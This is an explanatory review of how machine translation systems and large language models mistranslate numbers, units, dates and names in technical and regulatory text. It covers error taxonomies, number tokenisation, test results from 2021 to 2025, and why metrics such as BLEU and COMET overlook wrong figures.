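# Preserving numbers and named entities when language models translate technical and regulatory text

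## What must stay the same when a technical text is translated

Manuals, technical standards, safety reports and laws often have to work in several languages, and software now does much of the translating. This software is either a neural machine translation system, which is a neural network trained on sentences paired with their human translations, or a large language model (LLM), which is trained to continue text of all kinds and translates when a user asks. Both write fluent sentences in the major languages. But a technical text also depends on quantities, units, thresholds, dates, article numbers, product codes and names, which a fluent translation can still get wrong. One changed digit can alter a maximum dose or a reporting duty in a sentence that still reads well.

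Human translators also get these items wrong. Some official language versions of EU law contained wrong thresholds until a corrigendum, an official notice of correction, fixed them.

### An invented example

Take an invented sentence from an imaginary regulation:

> From 03/04/2026, providers of KX-2.5 must report losses above 1,500.5 kWh.

A careful German version might run:

> Ab dem 03.04.2026 müssen Anbieter von KX-2.5 Verluste über 1.500,5 kWh melden.

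The product code KX-2.5 is a do-not-translate item, a string that must reach the translation unchanged. Someone who searches a catalogue for "KX-2,5" may find nothing. The energy figure, 1,500.5, has to change. English groups thousands with a comma and marks decimals with a point, and German does the reverse, so the translator has to swap the two characters to keep the quantity the same. A German reader will take the English figure "1,500" for one and a half. The point in KX-2.5 therefore stays while the one in 1,500.5 becomes a comma, and only the context tells them apart.

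The date is already ambiguous in English, since a British reader takes 03/04/2026 for 3 April and an American reader takes it for 4 March. The German version above gives 3 April, so if the author was American, German providers will start reporting thirty days late. No rule about characters can resolve this, so the translator has to find out where the text comes from or ask which date is meant.

Researchers who test translation systems also have to choose between comparing strings and comparing values. In *Do Not Change Me*, Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek (2025) checked whether web addresses, bank account numbers and seven other kinds of item had exactly the same characters in source and translation. They left out dates and ordinary numbers because their formats differ between languages. In *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared values, and accepted the right number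 in digits or in words. They reported a pass rate, the share of test inputs in which the system translates the number perfectly, regardless of errors elsewhere in the sentence. A German translation that kept "1,500.5" would pass the string test but fail the value test.

### Nine kinds of error

The imaginary regulation continues, "The Energy Office publishes the reports under Article 12(3)." A translation of the two sentences can contain nine kinds of error that matter here: a wrong value, separator, unit, comparator, date, identifier, name or cross-reference, or an omission. The comparator is the wording that sets which side of a threshold counts. "Above 1,500.5 kWh" excludes a loss of exactly 1,500.5 kWh, while "at least" includes it. This error can be easy to make in German because "ab", the word that opens the German sentence, also means "from" a certain amount upwards, so "Verluste ab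 1.500,5 kWh" would include the threshold itself.

Two existing schemes cover much of what must stay the same. The broader one, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), began in 2014 in an EU-funded project and applies to both human and machine translation. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes its current form. Seven broad dimensions, including accuracy, branch into narrower error types. MQM-Full is the complete list, and MQM-Core contains the most widely used types. An evaluator assigns each error a type and a severity, and a formula converts these into a score. The World Wide Web Consortium's open *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* published a draft list in 2018 that defines more than 100 types with examples. Its accuracy errors include "number", as when a part is 124 mm long in the source and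 135 mm long in the translation.

The narrower scheme comes from a 2021 competition, or shared task, at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which involved predicting whether a translated sentence contained a critical error. *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2021) defines a critical error as a misleading deviation in meaning that may have consequences for health, safety, legal position, reputation, religion or money. Such an error can arise through mistranslation, deletion, or hallucination, which means adding content that the source lacks. The five categories are toxicity (TOX), health or safety risks (SAF), named entities (NAM), sentiment or negation (SEN), and numbers, units, dates and times (NUM). A named entity is an expression that picks out a particular person, body, place, law, product or model.

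The table sets the nine kinds of error beside both schemes.

| Error | Example from the invented text | MQM type (2018 draft) | WMT 2021 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 1.500,5 becomes 1.050,5 | Number | NUM |
| Separator | 1.500,5 becomes 1,500.5 | Number format | None, unless the value changes |
| Unit | kWh becomes MWh, same figure | Unit conversion | NUM |
| Comparator | "above" becomes "at least" | Mistranslation, no type of its own | No clear place |
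| Date | 3 April becomes 4 March | Date/time | NUM |
| Identifier | KX-2.5 becomes KX-2,5 | Should not have been translated | NAM, if at all |
| Name | Energy Office becomes Environment Office | Entity | NAM |
| Cross-reference | Article 12(3) becomes Article 13(2) | Number | NUM |
| Omission | The words "above 1,500.5 kWh" disappear | Omission | NUM, as a deletion |

The separator row is hard to classify. The 2018 draft puts number format under locale convention, which covers content that is correct but breaks local habits of presentation. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* likewise tells WMT annotators that breaches of local convention do not affect meaning in a critical way. That is often true, but an unchanged separator can change a number's value. In 2021, two commercial systems that Wang and colleagues tested translated into German a sentence about a disease whose reproduction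 number lies "between 9.718 and 9.911", and left both figures unchanged. A German reader would take both to be above nine thousand. The 2018 draft is itself inconsistent about German, treating the point as the thousands separator in one example and the comma in another.

Specia's test for units is whether the translation preserves the value. Translating 20 kilometres as 20 miles is a critical error because a driver relying on it would end up in the wrong place, but translating 0 Celsius as 32 Fahrenheit is not an error, even though every character changes.

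Names and identifiers need separate rows because a small error can matter more in an identifier. Under the WMT definition, a partly wrong name is acceptable if the reader can still tell who or what it refers to. That is reasonable for a person's name with a letter missing, but not for a serial number, where one wrong character may point to another product.

Comparators do not fit neatly into any of the categories. The 2018 draft includes a similar error among its examples of mistranslation, a warning against doses greater than 200 mg that loses its "not". Changing "above" to "at least" is harder to notice. The change hardly matters for a measured quantity, which will almost never be exactly 1,500.5 kWh, but it matters a good deal for a rule about firms with "more than 50 employees", since some firms have exactly 50.

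The WMT categories also overlap, since a wrong dose in a patient leaflet is both an error in a number and a risk to health. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, added two more categories, for instructions and for other critical changes of meaning, and had three translators per language mark 100 machine-translated sentences in Chinese, Italian and Arabic. The translators agreed well on whether a sentence contained a critical error, with an average kappa of 0.71 to 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), but less well on the type of error, with 0.42 to 0.62. Sorting errors by the item that changed, as the nine kinds do, avoids some of this problem, because an annotator can identify the item without first judging the harm.

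The WMT data are a poor guide to how often translations of regulations contain critical errors, because the organisers took English comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, full of insults and usernames, and translated them with a single system. In the training set, the share of sentences with a critical error ranged from 9% for Japanese to 28% for German. The WMT definition of a critical error is useful beyond this sample. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) applies it to operator manuals for farm implements, with a removed negation and a wrong number as examples. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) still uses the WMT data to train and test LLMs as error detectors.

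### How a system writes a number

Before a network processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that includes whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks and groups of digits. The network then computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next piece of the translation, given the source and the translation so far. The software picks one, usually among the most probable, adds it to the translation and repeats the step. This loop ordinarily has no separate operation for copying, so a number such as 1,500.5 comes out right only if each of its tokens is probable enough to be picked at its step, as with ordinary words.

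Wang and colleagues found that translation systems commonly drop or add digits when the same digit repeats in a number. They gave systems a sentence containing 1000009 to translate into Chinese. The digits could have been copied unchanged, but one system wrote 100009 and another wrote 10009.

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that most tokenisers were designed to compress ordinary text. This makes numerals harder to preserve, because their meaning depends on each digit and its place. Tokenisers can also split the same string differently. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a 24-digit string written in groups of four. The tokeniser of EuroLLM, a European multilingual language model, splits it into 30 tokens, one for each digit and one for each group boundary. The tokeniser of OPUS, a family of small translation models, splits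 it into 12 pairs of digits. A model that works in pairs has to distinguish a hundred symbols rather than the ten single digits.

LLMs tokenize numbers in two main ways. According to the same 2026 paper on value-aware representations, Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models give each digit its own token. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers from left to right. Llama 3.1 8B, which *IGC* (2025) examines, does the same. For example, 15000 becomes "150" and "00", while 150000 becomes "150" and "000". The token "150" stands for 150 hundreds in the first number and 150 thousands in the second, and the model can tell which only from the length of the whole number. Many commercial models' tokenizer designs are not public, so *When Tokenization is Secretly Output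 Supervision* (2026) leaves those models out of its classification.

How a number is split into tokens also affects how many digits a model must produce at once. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains that a model with multi-digit tokens must produce up to three digits of an answer in one step, while a model with single-digit tokens can leave the later digits for later steps. Single-digit tokens make the sequence longer, as the review *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

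Most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over to translation. *Tokenization counts* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added numbers much more accurately when commas made the three-digit groups line up with the thousands. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) likewise found that some newer models did as well or better with correctly placed commas, and somewhat worse with most other formats. Copying a figure needs no arithmetic, so the effect on copying could be small. There is little direct evidence from translation. Across the seven models for which Wisniewski and colleagues could count tokens, those that split items into more tokens tended to copy them better, but the correlation was 0.39 and not statistically significant, and the largest model had 120 times as many parameters as the smallest. Within single models, they found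 a clearer pattern for some kinds of item. The more tokens an e-mail address took up, the more likely OPUS was to get it wrong (a correlation of 0.82), but for EuroLLM the link was weak.

Converting a number is closer to arithmetic. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand (wan) and a hundred million (yi), so 100.01 million cases become one yi and one wan. According to Wang and colleagues, the system has to work that out. The two commercial systems in their test produced 110.01 million and 100.1 million, both wrong.

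### From one figure to a whole document

A pass rate of 99% sounds safe, and in the first systematic tests, in 2021, systems fell well short of it on several kinds of number. Suppose a system does reach 99%, and a regulation contains 200 figures. If each error is independent of the others, the chance that all 200 figures are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times:

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87, or 87%.

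If a model translates each figure correctly 99% of the time, a document with 200 figures will contain two wrong ones on average. Assuming errors are independent, a document with only 69 figures has about a 50% chance of containing at least one error. For a 95% chance that all 200 are right, the model would need to translate each figure correctly about 99.97% of the time, or make roughly one error in 3,900 figures.

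Lommel and colleagues note that translation errors are neither independent nor spread evenly through a text, and that some occur only because another error triggered them. Clustering lowers the chance that a document contains any error. Suppose the 200 figures stood in four tables of fifty, and the system had a 99% chance of getting each table entirely right and otherwise got it entirely wrong. Only about 4% of documents would contain an error, but each of those would have at least fifty wrong figures. Uneven difficulty can raise the chance of an error. If 198 of the figures were trivial and two always failed, 99% of the figures would still be right, but every translation of the document would contain errors. The 87% is best treated as a rough estimate.

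Ordinary quality control is not designed to find two wrong figures in a long text. The simplest MQM score subtracts the percentage of the text that contains errors from 100, so one wrong word in 5,000 gives 99.98. MQM users can set heavier penalties for severe errors, but these apply only if someone notices the error, and Lommel and colleagues describe evaluators who work from samples because checking everything is impractical. If errors are independent and each figure has a 99% chance of being correct, a reviewer who checks 20 of the 200 figures has an 18% chance of finding a wrong one. Figures are at least easy to list and compare, and W3C's draft marks errors in numbers, dates and names as ones that software may be able to detect.

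## Early tests of number translation, and why quality scores missed the errors, 2021 to 2023

Researchers and companies usually compare translation systems by a single quality score that a program calculates over many test sentences. The score reflects average quality, so a few wrong numbers barely change it. In 2021 Wang and colleagues tested number translation separately and found that leading systems got many numbers wrong. Newer systems have since replaced all those in this section, and newer scoring programs have replaced most of the old ones, so the pass rates below do not describe current systems. BLEU, the best-known score, still works the same way.

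### Random numbers in fixed sentences

Wang and colleagues adapted CheckList, a 2020 method that tests language systems the way engineers test software, with many small tests that each check one ability. They tested whether a system could translate four kinds of numbers: integers such as 914, decimals such as 3.28, numbers in words such as "fifty-two dollars and seven cents", and numbers with separators such as 123,456.12, which is written 123.456,12 in German.

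For each ability they took five English sentences from two public collections, one of texts about COVID-19 and one of sentences from Wikipedia, and removed the number from each to make a template, such as "There have been … confirmed cases of COVID19 to date." A program filled the gap with random numbers in 25 formats, which set features such as the number of digits and the position of the decimal point. Integers had one to ten digits, decimals had one to four places, and number words went up to trillions. The appendix lists 165 filled sentences, between 35 and 50 for each ability, so one failure changes a pass rate by two to three points. Because only the number changes within a template, a failure can be attributed to the number rather than the wording around it.

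Wang and colleagues tested two popular commercial services, A and B, and a group of research models from 2019 and 2020, R. Newer systems have long since replaced all three. The tests paired English with German and Chinese, for which developers have plenty of training text, and with Tamil and Nepali, for which they have little. The tests covered both directions of each pair, except that service B did not offer Nepali. The table shows the published average pass rates, in per cent.

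| Ability | Service A | Service B | Research models R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integers | 88.5 | 96.0 | 92.8 |
| Decimals | 88.1 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| Number words | 61.1 | 83.2 | 68.2 |
| Separators | 84.6 | 89.5 | 72.6 |
| All four | 80.6 | 90.4 | 77.8 |

Number words were the hardest, with an average of 70.8% across the three systems. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because writers seldom spell numbers out, so there are few training examples. Integers were the easiest, but every system failed on some of them in at least one language.

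One of these averages appears to be wrong. The paper reports 61.1% for service A on number words, but the eight results behind that average (77.5, 82.0, 87.5, 87.0, 100, 96.0, 7.5 and 46.7) have a mean of 73.0%. With that correction, the average for number words is about 74.8%, and service A's overall figure rises from 80.6% to about 83.6%. Number words remain the hardest ability, and the ranking of the three systems doesn't change.

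Nepali distorts the comparison between systems much more. Service A passed only 18% of the integer tests from English into Nepali and 7.5% of the tests with number words, which lowers its average. Service B's average covers only the six directions without Nepali. Over those six directions, service A averages 95.5%, service B 90.4% and the research models 88.7%, so service A was the best of the three, although it comes second in the published averages.

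The research models had trouble translating from Nepali into English, where they passed 88% of the integer tests, 1.6% of the decimals, 5.3% of the number words and none of the separators. Wang and colleagues blame the models' low average on the opposite direction, English into Nepali, but the detailed results there range from 60% to 72%. The paper's conclusion that a system does about equally well in both directions of a language pair roughly holds for German, Chinese and Tamil, but not for Nepali, where service A passed 18% of the integer tests one way and 98% the other.

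Tamil had the highest averages, 99.6% from English and 97.4% into English, against about 86% and 87% for German, so the amount of training text cannot be the only factor. A likely reason is that modern Tamil text uses the same digits and decimal point as English, so a system can copy most numbers, whereas for German it has to swap commas and points.

### What the errors looked like

The separator errors were often very large. Services A and B translated "9,756.001 miles" into German as "9.756.001 Meilen", which a German reader takes for nearly ten million miles. From German to English, all three systems translated "85,619 Stunden" as "85,619 hours", which turned a flight of just under 86 hours into one of almost ten years.

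When a number is written in words, a system can lose part of it or put its parts in the wrong order. Service A translated "ninety thousand six hundred thirty-eight dollars" into Chinese as 96,388, and service B translated it as 9,638. Chinese financial documents use special, more elaborate characters for numbers. Service A translated a price of 361 yuan in these characters into English as "three hundred and one yuan", and the research models translated it as "one dollar".

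Nepali has its own set of digits, so a system has to either convert each digit or leave it unchanged. Service A turned 670 cases into 70,700 and mixed the two sets of digits within the number. Translating from Nepali into English, the research models dropped an 8 from 518,889 and wrote 51889.

Units and large numbers caused tenfold errors. The research models translated 7.415 million into Chinese as 74.15 wan instead of 741.5 wan. One wan is ten thousand, so their translation means 741,500. Service B translated a Chinese sentence about a ten-metre wire and a five-decimetre wire, and gave the second length as five metres.

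Wang and colleagues proposed four remedies and left all of them for future work:

- Treat numbers separately. A program finds each number in the source, translates it by rule and inserts the result into the translation, as older statistical systems did.
- Add training examples with rare number words and units, such as decimetres or the Chinese financial characters.
- Change how the tokeniser splits numbers, so that it always produces single digits or meaningful groups, such as groups of three in English.
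- Compare the numbers in the translation with those in the source afterwards, with the same program that computes the pass rate.

More training examples may help with a word like "decimetres", but there are too many possible ten-digit numbers to cover by example. A program that checks the translation afterwards does not change the translation system, but it can catch any kind of wrong value if it recognises every valid way of writing the right one.

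They also saw a security risk. Developers often train translation systems on back-translations, which another system produces from text in one language. An attacker who knows which numbers that system gets wrong could plant them in the text, and the errors would enter the training data.

### Test sentences from ChatGPT

Hand-made templates limit how varied a test can be, and each new kind of item needs new templates. In *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write the test sentences instead, in the now outdated GPT-3.5 version of May 2023. They first asked it for sentences that each contain exactly one item of a given kind, such as a decimal, in square brackets. A program discarded duplicates and faulty sentences and repeated the request until it had 1,000 sentences.

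The researchers used a second prompt to collect as many valid translations of each item as possible. For "kilometers" in Spanish, the list is "kilómetros" and "km". A translation passes if it contains any string on the list, so a German translation of 4200.4 may contain either "4200,4" or "4.200,4". The pass rate is an average over distinct values, so a few common values don't dominate it. Each rate has a 95% confidence interval.

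The tests covered integers, decimals, large numbers such as "200 billion", physical units, currencies, names, web addresses, emojis and idioms. Ferrando and colleagues ran them from English into German, Spanish and Japanese on six open models from 2020 to 2022 and one unnamed commercial system. Newer systems have since surpassed all seven.

The commercial system had the best score on COMET, a learned quality metric, in all three languages. But from English into Japanese, it had the lowest pass rate for large numbers, between 17% and 21%, compared with 36% to 52% for the five other systems tested.

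Japanese groups large numbers as Chinese does, so a system has to convert "1.366 billion" into other units. German has a word for a billion, "Milliarde", so a system only has to change the decimal separator. Every system passed at least 95% of the large-number tests in German.

Larger models usually passed more tests, but there were exceptions. Meta's NLLB model with 600 million parameters passed between 62% and 67% of the tests for translating decimals from English into Spanish, while the version with 3.3 billion parameters passed only 40% to 45%.

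Some failures came from the test's conventions. The commercial system did worse than all the others on Spanish integers because it wrote 12,577 with a comma. Some Spanish-speaking countries accept this, but the test's list of valid translations did not include it. The writers of such a test have to decide which country's readers it is for.

Ferrando and colleagues also checked the method on Spanish by reviewing 100 passes and 100 failures by hand for each kind of item. The passes were mostly right, but the failures for units, large numbers and currencies included many valid translations that ChatGPT had left off the list. After they extended the lists, the remaining errors were negligible. Pass rates rose for all the systems, and the order of the systems hardly changed. They did not repeat this check for Japanese numbers, so the 17% to 21% may be too low. All the systems were tested against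 the same list, but one that wrote numbers in an unusual, valid way would be wrongly failed more often than the rest, as the Spanish comma shows.

### Why BLEU hardly reacts to a wrong number

BLEU dates from 2002 and compares the output with a reference translation by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For n from 1 to 4, the precision p is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The score is

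BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty, which lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1.

Take an invented reference of 20 words, leaving out the full stop:

> Providers of large models must report every serious safety incident to the national authority within 15 days of its discovery

Suppose that a system's output is identical except that it has "50 days". Every n-gram that includes the changed word stops matching.

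| n | n-grams in the output | With the changed word | Still matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 17 | 4 | 13 |

Both sentences have 20 words, so BP is 1 and the score is

(19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.858

BLEU users multiply this by 100, which gives about 86. Suppose another output keeps "15 days" but has "each" where the reference has "every". This also breaks ten n-grams in the same pattern, so the score is again about 86. BLEU therefore gives this good translation the same score as the one that more than triples the deadline.

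An output with the wrong deadline can even score higher than one with only synonym changes. If the output has "each" for "every" and "regulator" for "authority", the n-gram precisions fall to 18/20, 15/19, 12/18 and 9/17 and the score to about 71, which is 15 points below the output with the wrong deadline. The position of the error also matters. The last word of a sentence belongs to only one n-gram of each length, so a wrong number there lowers the score by only five points, to 95.

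BLEU usually scores a whole test set at once, pooling matches across sentences before computing the precisions. If 1,000 translated sentences of 20 words each match their references except for one wrong number in mid-sentence, the score drops by about 0.014 points out of 100. Researchers commonly report BLEU to one decimal place, so rounding hides the error.

Wang and colleagues blamed BLEU for missing number errors, since a wrong number is typically a single wrong token. Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, likewise point out that a metric that counts n-grams penalises a synonym as much as a wrong name. By the end of 2022, the organisers of the yearly comparison of metrics at WMT were recommending neural metrics instead of BLEU. Their report, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), has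 "Stop Using BLEU" in its subtitle.

### Learned metrics and the size of the penalty

A learned metric is a neural network that grades translations. COMET, the one that appears most often in these studies, converts the source, the output and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a second network, trained on human ratings, computes a score from them. Its variant COMET-QE does quality estimation, which means that it scores the output against the source without a reference. Such metrics can treat "each" and "every" as equivalent, but they may also treat 15 and 50 as similar, since both are plausible numbers of days.

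Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, tested whether metrics detect translation errors. They took machine translations into English from ten languages, corrected the bad ones, and then introduced one error at a time, drawn from 35 types. In one pair, a consulate "established in 1979" becomes one "established in 1997". A metric gets a pair right if it scores the original above the altered version, and a tie counts as wrong. The table gives, for several metrics, the percentage of pairs each got right.

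| Metric | Type | Wrong number | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Counts n-grams | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| COMET | Learned, with reference | 80.4 | 98.8 |
| COMET-QE | Learned, no reference | 53.2 | 85.4 |
| BLEURT | Learned, with reference | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| PRISM | Learned, with reference | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| PRISM-QE | Learned, no reference | 99.5 | 95.3 |

COMET did worse than BLEU on numbers, and COMET-QE performed close to chance. PRISM-QE also works without a reference and scored 99.5%, so the lack of a reference does not explain COMET-QE's result. These were the 2021 versions of COMET and COMET-QE, which their developers have since replaced.

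The other learned metrics look safe in this table, but the table only records which version scored higher, and a tiny difference is enough. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the penalty. They divided the loss from each error by the loss from replacing the whole translation with an empty one (in practice a single full stop):

z = (score of the original − score with the error) / (score of the original − score of the empty translation)

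For a wrong number, the penalty z, as a fraction of the penalty for an empty translation, ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07 depending on the metric. For a word repeated four times, which is clumsy but misleads nobody, z ranged from 0.086 to 0.72. BERTScore, another learned metric, penalized a sentence in lower case (0.33) much more than a wrong number (0.044). In real use, a metric compares translations that differ in many ways at once, so better wording can easily outweigh the small penalty for a wrong number, and the translation with the wrong figure can score higher.

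DEMETR covers only translation into English, with sentences of 15 to 25 words taken mostly from news and informational texts. It therefore provides little evidence about long regulatory sentences or translation into other languages.

### When the wrong translation looks more like the reference

In DEMETR, the right and wrong translations are identical except for the error. This was also true of earlier tests at WMT, which most neural metrics passed. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) considered this design too simple, so in *ACES* they built a test for numbers and names with three levels of difficulty.

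One example is a sentence about the musicians who influenced an album, including Madonna. At the first level, the right and wrong translations differ only in that the wrong one replaces Madonna with "Garza". At the second level, the wrong translation copies the reference except for that name, and the right one is worded slightly differently from the reference. At the third level, the wrong translation is again a near copy, but the right one is worded very differently. A metric that rewards similarity to the reference will tend to favour the wrong translation at this level.

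ACES contains 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, and covers 68 kinds of error. Dates have their own test, in which "Nov." is a valid translation for November and "August" is not. So do units, where 100 feet may become 30.5 metres but not 100 metres. The score for each test is

τ = (right choices − wrong choices) / (right choices + wrong choices)

Each metric's score runs from −1 to 1, with ties counted as wrong, and 0 means the metric chose the right translation half the time. Amrhein and colleagues report one average for a group of tests that covers numbers, names, dates and units, as well as nonsense words and some invented content from real systems. BLEU averaged −0.420, meaning it chose the right translation about 29% of the time. The 2020 version of COMET averaged 0.016, or 51%, and the 2022 version 0.461, or 73%. The best metric on these tests, a version of Google's MetricX, averaged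 0.713, or 86%. These averages do not separate numbers from the other errors, but they show clear progress within two years and a remaining error rate that is high for a safety check.

When Amrhein and colleagues plotted the average results at each level for numbers and names alone, metrics that use a reference got worse much faster from the first level to the third than metrics that use only the source and the output. This fits their advice that developers give more weight to the source and less to the reference's wording. Do-not-translate items were easier, with an average τ of 0.735 across all the metrics, though this test had only 100 examples. In one example, the translation gives the song "The Toxic Waltz" a German title.

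Alves and colleagues came to a similar result with a smaller set and a tool called SMAUG, which generates the errors automatically. SMAUG blanks out a number in a reference translation and has a language model fill the gap, discarding the result if the model fills in the original number. For names it also requires a difference of at least five characters, but it keeps small changes to numbers because moving one comma is usually a critical error. The correct translation in each pair comes from a translation system, and the researchers picked examples in which its wording differs from the reference. After a manual check they had 147 examples for numbers and 98 for names, or about 50 for each kind of error and language pair. The examples cover translation between English and Portuguese and from Spanish into English.

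The metrics at WMT in 2022 did better on this set than the older baselines. Several scored the bad translation lower than the good one, but names and numbers remained weak points, and results varied widely among metrics. About 50 examples per cell are enough to show such a weakness, but not to rank metrics with similar results.

### When a metric chooses the translation

A weak metric does the most harm when software uses it to pick translations. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this effect to test metrics. They trained systems to translate between German and English and drew 100 random translations of each sentence. They then used a metric to score each translation against all the others, treating those as references, and selected the one with the highest average score. If the metric misses a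 certain kind of error, that error will show up in the selected translations.

For a German sentence in which someone leaves a band in 1970, the translation that scored best with COMET gives the year as 1980. The one that scored best with chrF++, which counts matching runs of characters and words, keeps 1970. Amrhein and Sennrich checked all the apparent number errors by hand and found that 4.4% of the numbers were wrong when translations were selected with BLEU, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with the 2021 version. The 2021 version was trained on MQM ratings, so more detailed training data did not fix the problem. It also got only 80.4% of the number pairs right in DEMETR.

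Retraining the 2020 version with artificial errors helped only a little. For German into English, the match between the numbers in the source and those in the chosen translations rose from 90.3% to 92.7%, and for English into German from 89.1% to 90.2%. The human references scored about 93%, because the simple program that compared the numbers counts "3 pm" and "15:00" as a mismatch.

Most systems instead use beam search, which looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model. In this experiment it matched the numbers best, at about 96% in both directions. Amrhein and Sennrich concede that COMET's weakness may matter less for such output, but they note that Wang and colleagues also found many wrong numbers in beam search output. They add that training systems to maximise a metric's score could build the metric's blind spots into those systems.

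### Retests of newer metrics

Researchers have repeated some of these tests on later metrics. *ACES* (2023), a follow-up under the same name, describes resubmitting the whole challenge set to WMT in 2023 to test a new round of metrics. *xCOMET* (2023) presents a successor to COMET that marks the words it identifies as wrong and grades the severity of each error. Its developers used SMAUG to insert errors into translations from WMT 2023. The metric found the vast majority of these errors, with some variation by model size and language pair, and rated most as critical. Wrong numbers, wrong names and negation errors lowered sentence scores the most, by a median of about 20 points.

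That is a much stronger reaction than earlier versions of COMET had shown, although the two studies measured it differently. Much like in the easiest level of ACES, the good and bad translations in this test differ only by the inserted error. The test does not show whether xCOMET would rank a faithful but freely worded translation above one that nearly copies the reference but gives a wrong threshold.

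Others have since turned to LLM judges and to programs that check specifically for critical errors. Wisniewski and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier research on do-not-translate items, such as ACES and SMAUG, had tested whether metrics detect changes to these items. How often translation systems make such changes was a separate question.

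## Large language models and the conversion of numbers, 2024 to 2025

The tests from 2021 to 2023 covered dedicated translation systems. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Huawei's translation centre tested LLMs in detail on real business texts, translating between Chinese and English. The models copied most decimals correctly but often failed on amounts in the billions, whose digits the two languages group differently.

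### From yi to billions

English has a new name for every three digits and Chinese for every four: wan (10^4), yi (10^8) and wan yi (10^12). Large-unit conversion means working out the value of an amount and then expressing it in a unit of the other language. For 1000 yi, the steps are

1000 yi = 1000 × 10^8 = 10^11

10^11 = 100 × 10^9 = 100 billion

How far the decimal point moves in converting yi or wan depends on the size of the amount as well as on the unit. Dividing the number before yi by ten and writing "billion" works for 1000 yi, which is 100 billion, but 5 yi is 500 million, so the number grows a hundredfold. Similarly, 5000 wan is 50 million and 5 wan is 50 thousand. The two languages have matching units only at 10^12, where 3 wan yi is 3 trillion.

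Converting 3500 yi to 350 billion hardly changes the digits, so a mistake usually produces a plausible amount that is ten times too large or too small.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a Chinese sentence that describes a company and contains four dollar amounts. The table shows how each system translated the amounts into English, with errors in bold.

| System | Revenue (1000 yi) | Net profit (5000 wan) | Total assets (3500 yi) | Cash (134 yi) |
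|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 billion | 50 million | 350 billion | 13.4 billion |
| Google Translate | 100 billion | 50 million | 350 billion | 13.4 billion |
| Tower 7B | 100 billion | 50 million | **35 billion** | **1.34 billion** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | **10 billion** | 50 million | **35 billion** | **3.4 billion** |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 billion | **500 million** | 350 billion | 13.4 billion |
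| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 billion | 50 million | **3.5 trillion** | 13.4 billion |
| Qwen 72B | 100 billion | **500 million** | 350 billion | 13.4 billion |

All but one of the wrong amounts are off by a factor of exactly ten. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B's 3.4 billion, which is missing the first digit of 13.4. Reading yi as billion would produce the 405B model's 3.5 trillion, because 3500 billion is 3.5 trillion. An LLM also writes from left to right, so it has to produce "350" or "3.5" before the unit. After "3.5", neither "billion" nor "trillion" gives the right amount.

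Google Translate got all four amounts right, and Tang and colleagues count its translation as accurate. But it left out the words "net profit", so its sentence describes revenue as exceeding $100 billion and "reaching $50 million". A test that checks only the numbers will pass this translation, although it gives the $50 million as revenue instead of net profit.

### Ten types of number in business texts

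Tang and colleagues sorted the numbers in their data into ten types and wrote a list of acceptable translations for each number by hand. A translation passes if it matches any entry on the list. The list for "2.82 billion" has seven entries, including the full number in digits, 28.2 yi, and the same amount in Chinese characters.

They tested nine models. Three specialise in translation: Meta's NLLB, BLOOMZ-7B-MT and Tower 7B. The other six are general models: Mistral 7B, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2, and GLM-4 9B from the Chinese company Zhipu. All date from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the number of test items of each type and the pass rate in per cent, averaged over the nine models.

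| Type | Example | Items into Chinese | Pass rate | Items into English | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large unit | 2.82 billion | 693 | 81.9 | 197 | 78.0 |
| Range | between 300 and 500 | 165 | 90.9 | 413 | 89.4 |
| Decimal | 3.525 | 252 | 98.8 | 252 | 99.2 |
| Number string | 01074316-002 | 190 | 97.0 | 1,174 | 98.6 |
| Fraction | half | 45 | 92.0 | 23 | 81.1 |
| Ratio | 16:9 | 36 | 88.5 | 51 | 96.9 |
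| Negative number | minus two | 83 | 94.4 | 41 | 93.7 |
| Formula | 48 x 48 | 19 | 84.7 | 32 | 84.6 |
| Ordinal | 62nd | 336 | 95.1 | 700 | 96.1 |
| Special | three-fold | 131 | 93.1 | 97 | 87.1 |

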